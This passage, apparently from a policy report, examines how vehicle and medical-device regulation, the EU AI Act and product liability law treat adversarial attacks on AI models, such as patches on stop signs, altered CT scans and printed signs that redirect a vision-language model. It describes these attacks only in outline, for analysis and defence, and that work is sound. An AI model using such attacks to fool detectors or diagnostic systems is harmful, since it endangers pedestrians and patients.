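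Meyers and colleagues suggest running attacks on the model after every software change, as programmers do with other automated tests, and using the results to find error-prone classes. This is practical for digital attacks. But if the developer retrains the model every three months, repeating all 9,000 tests each time would mean 36,000 a year. The developer could instead run the digital tests for every group and reserve physical tests for the weakest groups and any whose results had worsened.

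## What do standards and regulators ask for?

No major standard or regulation for cars or medical devices appears to require developers to report robustness to attack separately for each group. Some regulators ask about attacks and unequal performance in separate provisions, but none sets a minimum robust accuracy. A developer can usually satisfy both demands without comparing how often the same attack succeeds on two groups.

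Regulations are legally binding on companies. Guidance is a regulator's explanation of how it interprets the law, and companies may comply with the law in other ways. Standards are voluntary technical documents, although a company may struggle to get a product approved without following one.

### Rules for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer can't get a new vehicle type approved without a certified system for managing cyber risks. The European Union has applied it to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

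An annex to the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, such as attacks on its servers, false messages sent to the car and tampering with software updates. Adversarial examples are not on the list, but the manufacturer must also assess any other relevant risk. Whether this includes a sticker on a stop sign is debatable. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the sticker changes what the car's electronics do without touching the car.

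Five voluntary standards cover neighbouring problems.

| Instrument | Subject | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Manufacturer must test its security measures; no pass mark for models |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Manufacturer rates each risk |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | Failure-rate targets for hardware |
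| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of what a system can do | Developer sets acceptance criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in vehicles | Developer gathers evidence for a safety argument |
| UL 4600 | Safety of vehicles that drive themselves | Safety case with independent assessment; no pass mark |

ISO 26262 gives the most precise numbers. Its target for functions in the highest risk class is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. This target covers events such as a memory chip breaking down, but not a network misreading a sign with a patch on it, because the hardware has not failed.

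ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more relevant to adversarial robustness because it covers errors that come from a model's training and data. Like UL 4600, it leaves the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could include attack results for each group in that argument, but neither document sets a maximum attack success rate.

### A misread sign between two teams

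Carmakers often have separate safety and security teams, and both can overlook an attack that makes a car misread its surroundings. Suppose a sticker makes a car miss a stop sign. A safety engineer who follows ISO 26262 looks for a malfunction and finds none. Under ISO 21448, the engineer would normally treat a missed sign as a performance limit, but that standard excludes deliberate attacks. A security engineer who follows ISO/SAE 21434 traces the ways into the car's electronics, but the attacker doesn't need access to them. Each engineer could reasonably assume that the problem belongs to the other team.

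The boundary between safety and security is harder to apply because it depends on intention. If a sticker causes the detector to miss a sign, the safety team is responsible unless someone designed the sticker to fool the detector, in which case the security team is. The camera receives the same image either way, and investigators may never learn who put the sticker there or why.

The standards allow a better arrangement. ISO 26262 requires companies to set up communication between their safety and security teams. The security team can list the correct reading of signs as something to protect and treat the roadside as a possible route of attack. One workable solution is to make the safety team responsible for every misread sign, whatever the cause, and have the security team design the attacks used in testing.

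American guidance is more explicit about such attacks. In *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), the US road safety agency NHTSA recommends that manufacturers consider altered road signs, lidar spoofing and attempts to provoke false positives in machine learning. The guidance is not binding and does not specify a test.

NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which is binding in the US, comes closer to testing by group. It includes tests with adult mannequins and one in which a child mannequin runs out from behind parked cars. The child test is useful because detectors miss children much more often than adults. But the tests don't include attempts to fool the detector, and one child mannequin can't represent all children, just as one simulated construction worker could not represent others. The rule also covers new cars in general, not self-driving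 ones in particular. For automated driving, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, but these reports can reveal a weakness only after it has contributed to a crash.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, but accepts compliance with Regulation 155 as proof. Any doubt about whether Regulation 155 covers stickers and road patches therefore also applies to Regulation 157. The UN's vehicle forum planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026, which would rely on a safety case and audits of how the manufacturer manages safety.

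### The FDA's two sets of questions

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA regulates only some health software as medical devices. A model that looks for bleeding on a brain scan is a device, but an insurer's model that only checks claims probably isn't. The FDA's device rules would then not apply to the insurer's model, even though billing fraud is one of the more plausible motives for attacking an image-reading system.

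US law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to have processes that keep the devices secure. In 2023 the FDA issued general guidance on how to comply, and it issued the current version in February 2026. The guidance is final but not binding. The 2023 version sets security objectives, such as authenticity, availability and confidentiality, for all kinds of device software.

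The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers threats specific to AI, including model evasion, meaning attacks with adversarial examples. Under a separate heading on bias, it warns that attackers "could exploit known biases using adversarial examples". This is the closest the draft's cybersecurity section comes to saying that some patients may be easier targets than others.

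The recommended tests do not address that warning. The minimum is fuzz testing and penetration testing. In fuzz testing, engineers feed the software malformed files to see whether it fails. An adversarial scan is a valid file with plausible pixel values, so fuzz testing is unlikely to reveal the model's vulnerability to it. In penetration testing, experts try to break into the system, but they might find a way to alter a scan without measuring how the model responds to the change.

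The FDA also recommends that manufacturers explain why their tests suit the model's risks. A reviewer could cite this recommendation to ask for results under PGD or a stronger attack. But the cybersecurity section specifies no attack method, perturbation budget or maximum success rate, so two manufacturers could follow it and produce results that nobody can compare.

The agency suggests adversarial training and strict checks on inputs to reduce the risk of evasion. It asks manufacturers who use adversarial training to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. This request is sensible but would be more useful if manufacturers also had to show which patients are affected by the loss.

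In the section on performance validation, the FDA warns that good results in some subgroups can hide poor results in others. It recommends a plan for comparing results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and by disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, such as the brand of camera. If the manufacturer has no demographic data, it should explain why it has none and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

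Unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, these comparisons need only include "reasonable numbers" of patients, which may be too few for a statistically reliable result. If a device detects disease in 27 of 30 older women, for instance, its true detection rate for such women could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. An attack's success rate, measured on the same 27 correctly diagnosed scans, would be equally uncertain.

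Other parts of the draft would help a reviewer judge the risk of a transfer attack. The manufacturer should describe the model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one, and should name any pre-trained model and the data used to train it. Reviewers would then know whether the device shares its starting point with networks that any attacker can download. The recommended public summary reveals less to an attacker because it gives only the model's general class, the model's limitations and a description of the data.

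The FDA also cautions that telling users about a significant risk may not control it adequately, even when the risk is poor performance in part of the intended population. The same reasoning applies to attacks, since a label stating that a model is easy to fool on children's scans does little to protect a child whose scan someone has altered.

The FDA had still not finalised the draft in October 2026. It had placed the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which covers guidance it will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it had become one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance indicates a recommendation, not a requirement.

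### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and other attacks on the model.

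The Act sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate. It relies on technical standards to supply the detail and on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may also leave out the most plausible attackers in medicine. A dermatologist who alters a photograph before submitting it to an insurer's model is authorised to send images to that model. That permission arguably doesn't extend to altered images, but the wording much better describes an outsider who breaks into a hospital network.

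The European Commission considered whether it needed to regulate accuracy and robustness, since companies have to make products that work. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) quotes the Commission's answer that legal requirements would make substandard companies improve. This argument is stronger for robustness to attacks than for ordinary accuracy, because a hospital can notice when a model often disagrees with its radiologists but has no easy way to compare how well two products resist an attack.

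Nolte and colleagues identify four problems in Article 15. The first is its vocabulary. In machine learning, robustness includes resistance to attack, but the Act uses the word for resistance to unintentional errors and faults, and places resistance to attack under cybersecurity. A company could therefore correctly describe a model as robust under the Act after testing it only on noisy scans and images from a new X-ray machine.

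The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity appeared late in the AI Act's history. The Commission's expert group in 2019 and its white paper in 2020 both included resistance to attack under robustness. The first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity, but one of the recitals, which explain the binding articles, still uses the older meaning. The EU's Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity differently from the AI Act, covering both intentional and unintentional threats. A system certified under that law can still count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

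The second problem is that the AI Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models on their own. The results can differ greatly. Most of the attacks tested on four production cars failed, even though they had often fooled research models. A medical developer could argue that a system with a vulnerable model is still safe because a radiologist reads every scan. That may be right, but neither a test of the model alone nor a promise that a radiologist will read the scans can prove it.

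Third, Article 15 does not explain what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. The best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of about 75%, which is about 18 percentage points below its accuracy on unaltered images. One company selling such a model might report the first figure, and another the second. Both would be right, but a buyer could not compare the two products without knowing the accuracy of each on unaltered images.

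Finally, the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, so it is unclear how far a model's resistance to attack may fall after an update before its performance stops being consistent. "Consistent" also refers to performance over time, so a model that is much easier to fool on women's scans than on men's might still count as consistent if its performance stays the same every year.

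### Bias and representative data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health and safety or lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used.

Better data may improve ordinary performance for a neglected group, but it does not guarantee equal resistance to attack. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, yet adversarial training on it protected cars far better than cats. A developer could therefore meet a strict rule on representative data and still have a large gap in robustness between groups.

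Article 13 of the Act, which covers the instructions that accompany a system, comes closer to joining the two demands. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested. A separate item in the same list requires them to describe, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific people or groups.

A regulator could try to read them together. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a diagnostic model that an attacker can easily fool on children's scans is arguably less able to achieve its purpose for children. But the Act's annex on technical documentation mentions "accuracy" for specific groups, not robustness, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it only has to break down ordinary accuracy by group.

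### How the Act reaches cars

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 of the AI Act exempts products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's vehicle type-approval rules, from most of the Act's requirements. Articles 107 and 109 amend the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain new rules under those laws for AI safety components.

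Any duty on carmakers to make their systems resist adversarial examples would therefore have to come from a later vehicle rule. The Commission could add one to the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, for example. But it can take a requirement into account without copying it, so it could also decide that Regulation 155 is enough. For now, sign recognition in a European car must meet the type-approval rules, but the developer doesn't have to prove compliance with Article 15.

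Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 was to apply directly to medical AI devices that need an outside assessment before sale, alongside existing medical device law. In December 2025, as part of a wider reform of that law, the Commission proposed treating medical devices like cars, to which Article 15 applies only indirectly. The change would avoid overlapping requirements, but it would also remove the clearest legal duty to protect diagnostic models from adversarial examples unless the EU added an equivalent duty to device law.

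The EU has also postponed the deadlines for the Act's high-risk duties. The Act originally gave AI in regulated products until August 2027 and other high-risk systems until August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

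### The draft European standard

Developers will look for the missing detail in prEN 18282, a draft standard on cybersecurity for artificial intelligence. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote it to support the part of Article 15 that covers attacks. If the Commission accepts the final version and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Companies will still be free to comply in another way.

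The standard is late. Nolte and colleagues explain that the Commission had asked for standards by 30 April 2025. The draft went to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, and its wording may still change. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, which would give medical device makers almost 19 months to apply the standard before August 2028.

The draft has a section on preventing, detecting and responding to model evasion, and another on adversarial testing. The testing section covers which attacks are relevant, how to design the tests and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and a separate clause covers acceptance criteria. These provisions are much closer to what a robustness evaluation needs than the FDA's minimum of fuzz and penetration testing.

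CEN-CENELEC's definitions could affect which attacks companies test. They define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Stickers on a stop sign and posters of false signs are hardly small perturbations. The definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of inputs. A company that tested only small pixel changes could satisfy the first definition and miss many attacks covered by the second.

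The draft defines indirect prompt injection separately. The definition seems to include the printed signs that changed a vision-language model's driving decisions, although its examples are documents, web content and retrieved information.

Two principles in the introduction limit what the standard can achieve. It does not guarantee protection against every attack, and where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a developer may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is necessary because certified defences are too slow for some uses and don't exist for many kinds of attack. It also means two products could both follow the standard and offer very different protection.

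A third principle separates attacks from bias. CEN-CENELEC state that the standard does not replace requirements on data governance or fundamental rights, and expect companies to use it alongside other standards under the Act. The standard's table of contents has no clause on results by group. A European device maker could therefore end up with separate teams testing for attacks and bias, much as a carmaker has separate teams for security and safety.

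### Why two separate reports aren't enough

Nobody can calculate a robustness gap between patient groups from separate security and fairness reports. Suppose a device detects disease in 90% of sick men and 90% of sick women, and an attack hides the disease in 12% of the detected cases. If the test included equal numbers of sick men and women, the reports would be the same whether the attack succeeded on 12% of detected cases in each group or on 4% in men and 20% in women.

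Regulators could close this gap with a small change to what they already request. The FDA could ask manufacturers to run their adversarial tests on the subgroups they use for performance validation, with the same attack and budget for each. The images already have the necessary labels, and digital attacks are easy to repeat. The main difficulty would be collecting enough images from small groups.

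The strongest objection to the test is that attackers could use the results to choose whom to target. This is a reason to take care over what is published, but not to avoid the test. A manufacturer could give the regulator the full results in confidence and publish only whether every group met the required limit. Secrecy would protect less against attackers who could obtain the device or a good substitute, because they could run the same comparison themselves.

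## Who is liable when an attack on a system injures someone?

The attacker is liable, but an injured person who can't find the attacker will have to claim from a company, a driver or a hospital. Under new EU rules, the maker of a defective product must pay in full even if an attacker helped cause the injury. In the United States, the maker's liability varies by state and often depends on whether it could have used a safer design.

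No reported court decision appears to address an injury that someone caused with an adversarial example, and surveys of AI incidents have found no such crime. The closest American cases involved cars vulnerable to hacking. Federal appeals courts upheld the dismissal of owners' claims against Toyota and others in 2017 and against Fiat Chrysler in 2022, because the owners had not shown any actual injury. Any account of liability for an adversarial attack is therefore inference from general rules and from cases about other products.

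### Two cases and six possible defendants

Suppose someone sticks a printed patch on a stop sign. A car that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision fails to recognise the sign and hits a pedestrian at the junction.

In the second case, someone makes small changes to a CT scan in a hospital's archive. A diagnostic model labels the scan normal, although the tumour is still visible, and a radiologist agrees without looking closely. The patient learns of the cancer a year later.

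| Possible defendant | What the injured person must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The attacker altered the sign or scan, and this caused the injury | Someone else did it |
| Manufacturer of the car or diagnostic software | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | No product can resist every attack |
| Supplier of the model | The model itself was defective | The manufacturer used it in the wrong way |
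| Driver or fleet operator | Careless supervision or maintenance caused the crash | A careful driver could not have reacted in time |
| Hospital | Carelessness in protecting scans or supervising the software delayed the diagnosis | Its precautions matched those of similar hospitals |
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have found the tumour, and earlier treatment would have helped | Others would have missed it too |

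The pedestrian may not need to prove that there was an attack. A car that drives past a readable stop sign has failed whatever the reason, so the manufacturer may be the one who wants to show that someone altered the sign. Similarly, the patient's claim against the radiologist depends on whether the tumour was visible, not on why the model missed it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026). The 1985 rules still govern older products. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial update after the changeover may bring an older product under the new rules.

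The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs in a car or on a remote server, and its recitals add that AI providers should count as manufacturers. The pedestrian could therefore claim from the carmaker and, if the model was defective, from the model's supplier, and either might have to pay the whole amount. If the carmaker had used a free open-source model from volunteers, only the carmaker would be liable. A hospital that develops a model for its own use is also a manufacturer.

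A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. That should help people injured when an automatic emergency brake fails to protect them.

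The recitals confirm that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, but a successful attack does not prove a defect. The public can probably expect a car to approach a junction safely when a sign is damaged, because signs also get damaged without an attacker. It is harder to argue that people are entitled to a diagnostic model that no change to a scan can fool, since nobody knows how to build one. A product is also not defective merely because a competing product is more robust.

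Once the pedestrian has proved that a defect contributed to the injury, Article 13 prevents the manufacturer from paying less because a third party also contributed. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the attacker, but bears the loss if nobody finds them. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom they are responsible, can reduce the payment.

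Manufacturers also remain responsible for software they can still update. Suppose researchers publish a new patch attack two years after a car is sold, and the manufacturer never fixes the weakness. If an update was necessary to keep the car safe, the manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that the car was safe when sold. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the software. That defence looks weak for patches on signs, which researchers have studied since 2017. EU countries may also restrict it.

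### Getting the evidence

The patient is unlikely to know how the manufacturer tested its model. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. According to the recitals, this includes documents that the manufacturer must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. If a company had tested its model on thousands of altered scans but never sorted the results by sex, a court could therefore order it to sort them. A court probably could not order the company to run new attacks under the same rule, because that would go beyond compiling existing evidence.

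The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows that the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, might be such a rule once it applies. The FDA's recommendations would not count, because they are not EU law.

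A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The patient must still show that each presumed fact is likely, but she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

A company that never tested its model under attack has no results to disclose, and the directive does not expressly penalise it for that. Its lack of tests might still help the patient argue that the product was unsafe.

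### What EU countries have done so far

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported about two months before the deadline that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13 had made no significant progress. Germany has since published its law, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

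People injured in countries that miss the deadline may struggle to use the new rules, because under EU law an individual normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

Germany's evidence rules go further than the directive's. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers and regulators. A German patient who sued only the manufacturer might therefore obtain the model supplier's test results. A third party may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and refusing does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

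The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the notice withdrawing the proposal appeared on 6 October 2025. The new product liability rules don't cover careless driving or a careless reading of a scan, so claims against the driver, the hospital and the radiologist still depend on national law.

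### A safer design that was available

American product liability is mostly state law. Courts in some states ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many also weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and often require proof of a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost.

Adversarial training, an obvious alternative, may not be safer overall. In a hypothetical set of a million stop signs, 100 carry a patch. The car's current model misses 0.1% of ordinary signs and every patched one, or about 1,100 signs. An adversarially trained model misses half of the patched signs but 0.2% of ordinary ones, or about 2,050. The manufacturer could reasonably reply that the pedestrian's alternative would lead to more injuries.

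A change outside the model may be easier to defend. If the current car also checked a map and caught 80% of the signs its model missed, it would miss only about 220 signs. The pedestrian would have to show that such a check was practical at the time of sale and would have worked at that junction. Business groups would probably object. In a current case against Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) opposes any duty to adopt car features that aren't industry standard.

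### When the attacker's crime is foreseeable

An unforeseeable crime can break the legal link between a defect and an injury. A manufacturer may still be liable if the crime is a risk it should have guarded against. An injured pedestrian could cite years of published attacks on signs, and NHTSA's advice that manufacturers consider altered road signs, as evidence that an attack was foreseeable. The manufacturer could answer that there are no recorded attacks of this kind on the road.

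A manufacturer that took reasonable precautions can avoid liability even if the attack was foreseeable. After a woman died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule, a federal court in New York ruled in 1988 that the companies that made and sold it were not liable. Tampering was a known danger, but the packaging had more safeguards than federal rules required, and no packaging could stop every attacker. A carmaker could make the same argument about adversarial patches. The argument would be stronger if the company had tested its detector against known attacks, and weaker if the car had relied on a single camera with no other check.

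### Federal approval of medical devices

Federal law preempts, or blocks, some state claims against makers of medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that preemption bars most state claims about the safety of devices that have gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. A patient can still claim that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, if state law imposes the same duty. A recommendation in FDA guidance would probably not count as such a requirement.

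Most AI imaging software has reached the American market through 510(k) clearance, an easier route in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed design claims about a device cleared this way, so preemption probably would not stop the patient from arguing that the diagnostic software should have been more robust.

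The manufacturer might argue that it warned the hospital about altered scans. In most US states, the maker of a medical device can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. A warning does not excuse every unsafe design, but it could shift some of the responsibility to the hospital. EU law gives warnings less weight, because a manufacturer can't make an otherwise defective product safe by listing its dangers.

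### How a jury might divide the blame

In a 2019 crash that involved no attacker, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone and went through a junction at about 62 mph. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported on 9 November that Tesla was asking a federal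 appeals court to throw it out. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver was obviously careless, though it could still change on appeal.

An attacker would complicate the division of blame. Suppose the pedestrian's losses come to $10 million, and a jury considers the attacker 50% responsible, the manufacturer 30% and the driver 20%. If each pays only their own share and nobody finds the attacker, the manufacturer pays $3 million and the pedestrian does not recover the attacker's $5 million share.

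Some states don't let a careless defendant reduce its share by blaming a deliberate wrongdoer. Florida's Supreme Court took this view in 1997 in a case about a shooting in a shop's car park. If the same rule applied to the altered sign, the jury would divide the whole $10 million loss between the manufacturer and the driver. At the same 3:2 ratio, the manufacturer would pay $6 million. Under the EU directive, it could have to pay the full amount.

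### The hospital and the radiologist

In a malpractice case, the patient must show, usually with expert evidence, that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent radiologist. That standard still applies when a model labels the scan normal. If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, accepting the model's answer without properly examining the scan is probably negligent.

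If the attacker had erased the tumour from the scan, as CT-GAN can, the claim would be much weaker, because other competent radiologists would probably have missed the tumour too. The patient might have a stronger case against the hospital for leaving its archive open to intruders. US privacy rules require hospitals to protect electronic health records against improper alteration, and some state courts accept a breach of such rules as evidence of negligence. If an employee altered the scan, the hospital might also be liable for poor supervision.

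A hospital is usually liable for its employees' carelessness. It could also be liable for its own, such as using the software on patients the manufacturer had excluded or ignoring complaints about the software's answers.

The hardest thing to prove may be that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Britain's highest court rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself. Massachusetts has allowed this in malpractice cases since 2008. Its courts would multiply the full damages by the 17-point reduction, so a patient whose full damages were $1 million would receive $170,000.

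### Britain's insurer-first rule

Britain makes it simpler for people injured by self-driving vehicles to claim compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes or partly causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, who don't have to prove a defect. The insurer can then seek the money from anyone else who is legally responsible, including the manufacturer or the attacker.

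This rule would not help the pedestrian in the example, because it covers only vehicles the government has classed as self-driving. If the car had been in that class, its insurer would probably have had to pay despite the altered sign. If the owner had knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer would still have to pay the pedestrian but might recover the money from the owner.

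The rule leaves the argument about robustness to a later dispute between the insurer and the manufacturer. An insurer can afford experts more easily than a pedestrian can, and after several similar crashes it might notice a pattern that no single pedestrian could see. The insurer would still have to prove a defect under British product liability law, which dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software on its own. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 to include software and AI systems. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027.

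Germany partly achieves the same result by making a vehicle's keeper liable regardless of fault and requiring insurance. Neither country has an equivalent for patients, so a person whose tumour was missed must prove a defect or carelessness from the start.

### What a robustness gap could prove

If the pedestrian is a child, she might show that the patch hides children from the detector more often than it hides adults. This would not prove a defect by itself, because making the detector miss more adults would also remove the gap and leave her no safer. How often the attack succeeds on children and whether the carmaker could have reduced that rate are more important.

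Good protection for adults is some evidence that better protection for children was possible, but children may be harder to detect. Testing a changed model on both groups gives much stronger evidence. For instance, training with class weights and budgets gave the weakest class on CIFAR-10 much more protection. If the carmaker had obtained a similar result for children and ignored it, she could argue that a better design was available.

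Figures for each group can also help to show that a better design would have prevented this particular injury. Suppose that the attack hides 10% of adults and 40% of children from the current detector, and 8% and 14% from a safer version. If the safer version fails only where the current one does, the share of injuries it would have prevented is

children: (40 − 14) / 40 = 65%

adults: (10 − 8) / 10 = 20%

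In a civil case, the injured person usually has to show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true. The child meets that standard with 65%, but an adult with no other evidence doesn't. If nine in ten people in the test are adults, the average attack success rate falls from 13% to 8.6%, a drop that would have prevented only 34% of the injuries. A court that saw only the average might wrongly reject the child's claim. This argument is untested, and some courts want evidence about the individual crash as well as statistics. Testing the actual patch on both versions would help.

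If a manufacturer's own audit had found that attacks could hide children more easily than adults, the manufacturer could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. In the United States, knowingly ignoring a serious danger can lead to punitive damages. Knowledge matters less under the EU directive because the manufacturer is liable without fault, but the audit could defeat any argument that the defect could not have been discovered.

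The carmaker should also have known from published gaps in ordinary detection that children need attention, but those gaps don't show how much more often a patch hides children.

### Could liability discourage audits?

A company may avoid looking for a robustness gap because the results could later be used against it, and this incentive is strongest when the gap is expensive to fix. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of finding a serious gap. If closing the gap would cost $4 million and prevent $10 million in compensation, the audit saves an average of 0.5 × (10 − 4) = $3 million, which is more than it costs. If closing the gap would cost $12 million, a company that cared only about money would leave it open. The audit would then cost $1 million and, if it found the gap, create evidence that the company knew about it.

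Not knowing about a risk gives a company only limited protection. American negligence law also covers risks that a reasonable company would have discovered, and a court may find a company careless for not running a well-known test. The EU judges whether a defect was undiscoverable by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the manufacturer knew. But without an audit, it is harder for an injured person to discover the gap.

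US law already protects some efforts to improve safety. Federal courts generally don't allow evidence of a repair made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, though they may allow it to show that the repair was feasible if the manufacturer disputes this. The rule doesn't normally protect an audit done before the injury. Hospitals can keep some safety analyses confidential by reporting them to approved patient safety organisations, but the underlying medical records remain available.

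Lawmakers could require every manufacturer to test its systems under attack and report the results by group. They could also bar the use of an audit in court if the manufacturer met a deadline for fixing the problems it found. Without that condition, the rule would also protect companies that found a danger and left it in place.

### When unequal protection is discrimination

Discrimination law deals with unequal treatment rather than unsafe products. The recitals of the EU directive exclude discrimination alone as a ground for compensation, although someone who is physically injured can still claim for the injury. A pedestrian would also struggle to use American discrimination law against a carmaker, because it mainly covers relationships such as employment, housing and the provision of services, and the two have no such relationship.

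A patient has a clearer route to redress. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, on tools that support decisions about patient care. It prohibits hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding from using these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule does not directly cover a software maker that receives no such funding.

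Many image-reading models receive only the scan, so the duty to identify tools may not cover them, even though networks can often predict a patient's demographic group from the image. The general prohibition could still apply, but whether a robustness gap would violate it depends partly on whether the law prohibits only intentional discrimination or also disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more without sufficient justification.

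KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that removes disparate impact from HHS's enforcement of Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The rule on care decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210, is based on a different law, the Affordable Care Act, which borrows from Title VI. The status of 92.210 in late 2026 is uncertain, so hospitals should check its current text and how HHS enforces it.

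Even if disparate impact were enough for a claim, it would be hard to base one on a difference that appears only under attack. Until someone attacks, patients in both groups may receive equally accurate diagnoses. The hospital could argue that the attacker caused the unequal harm, and the patient could answer that the hospital chose to rely on a model that left her group more vulnerable. Her argument would be stronger if the hospital had known about the gap and could have switched to an equally accurate model without it. To prove intentional discrimination, she would have to show that the hospital acted because of her race or sex, not just that it knew about the gap.

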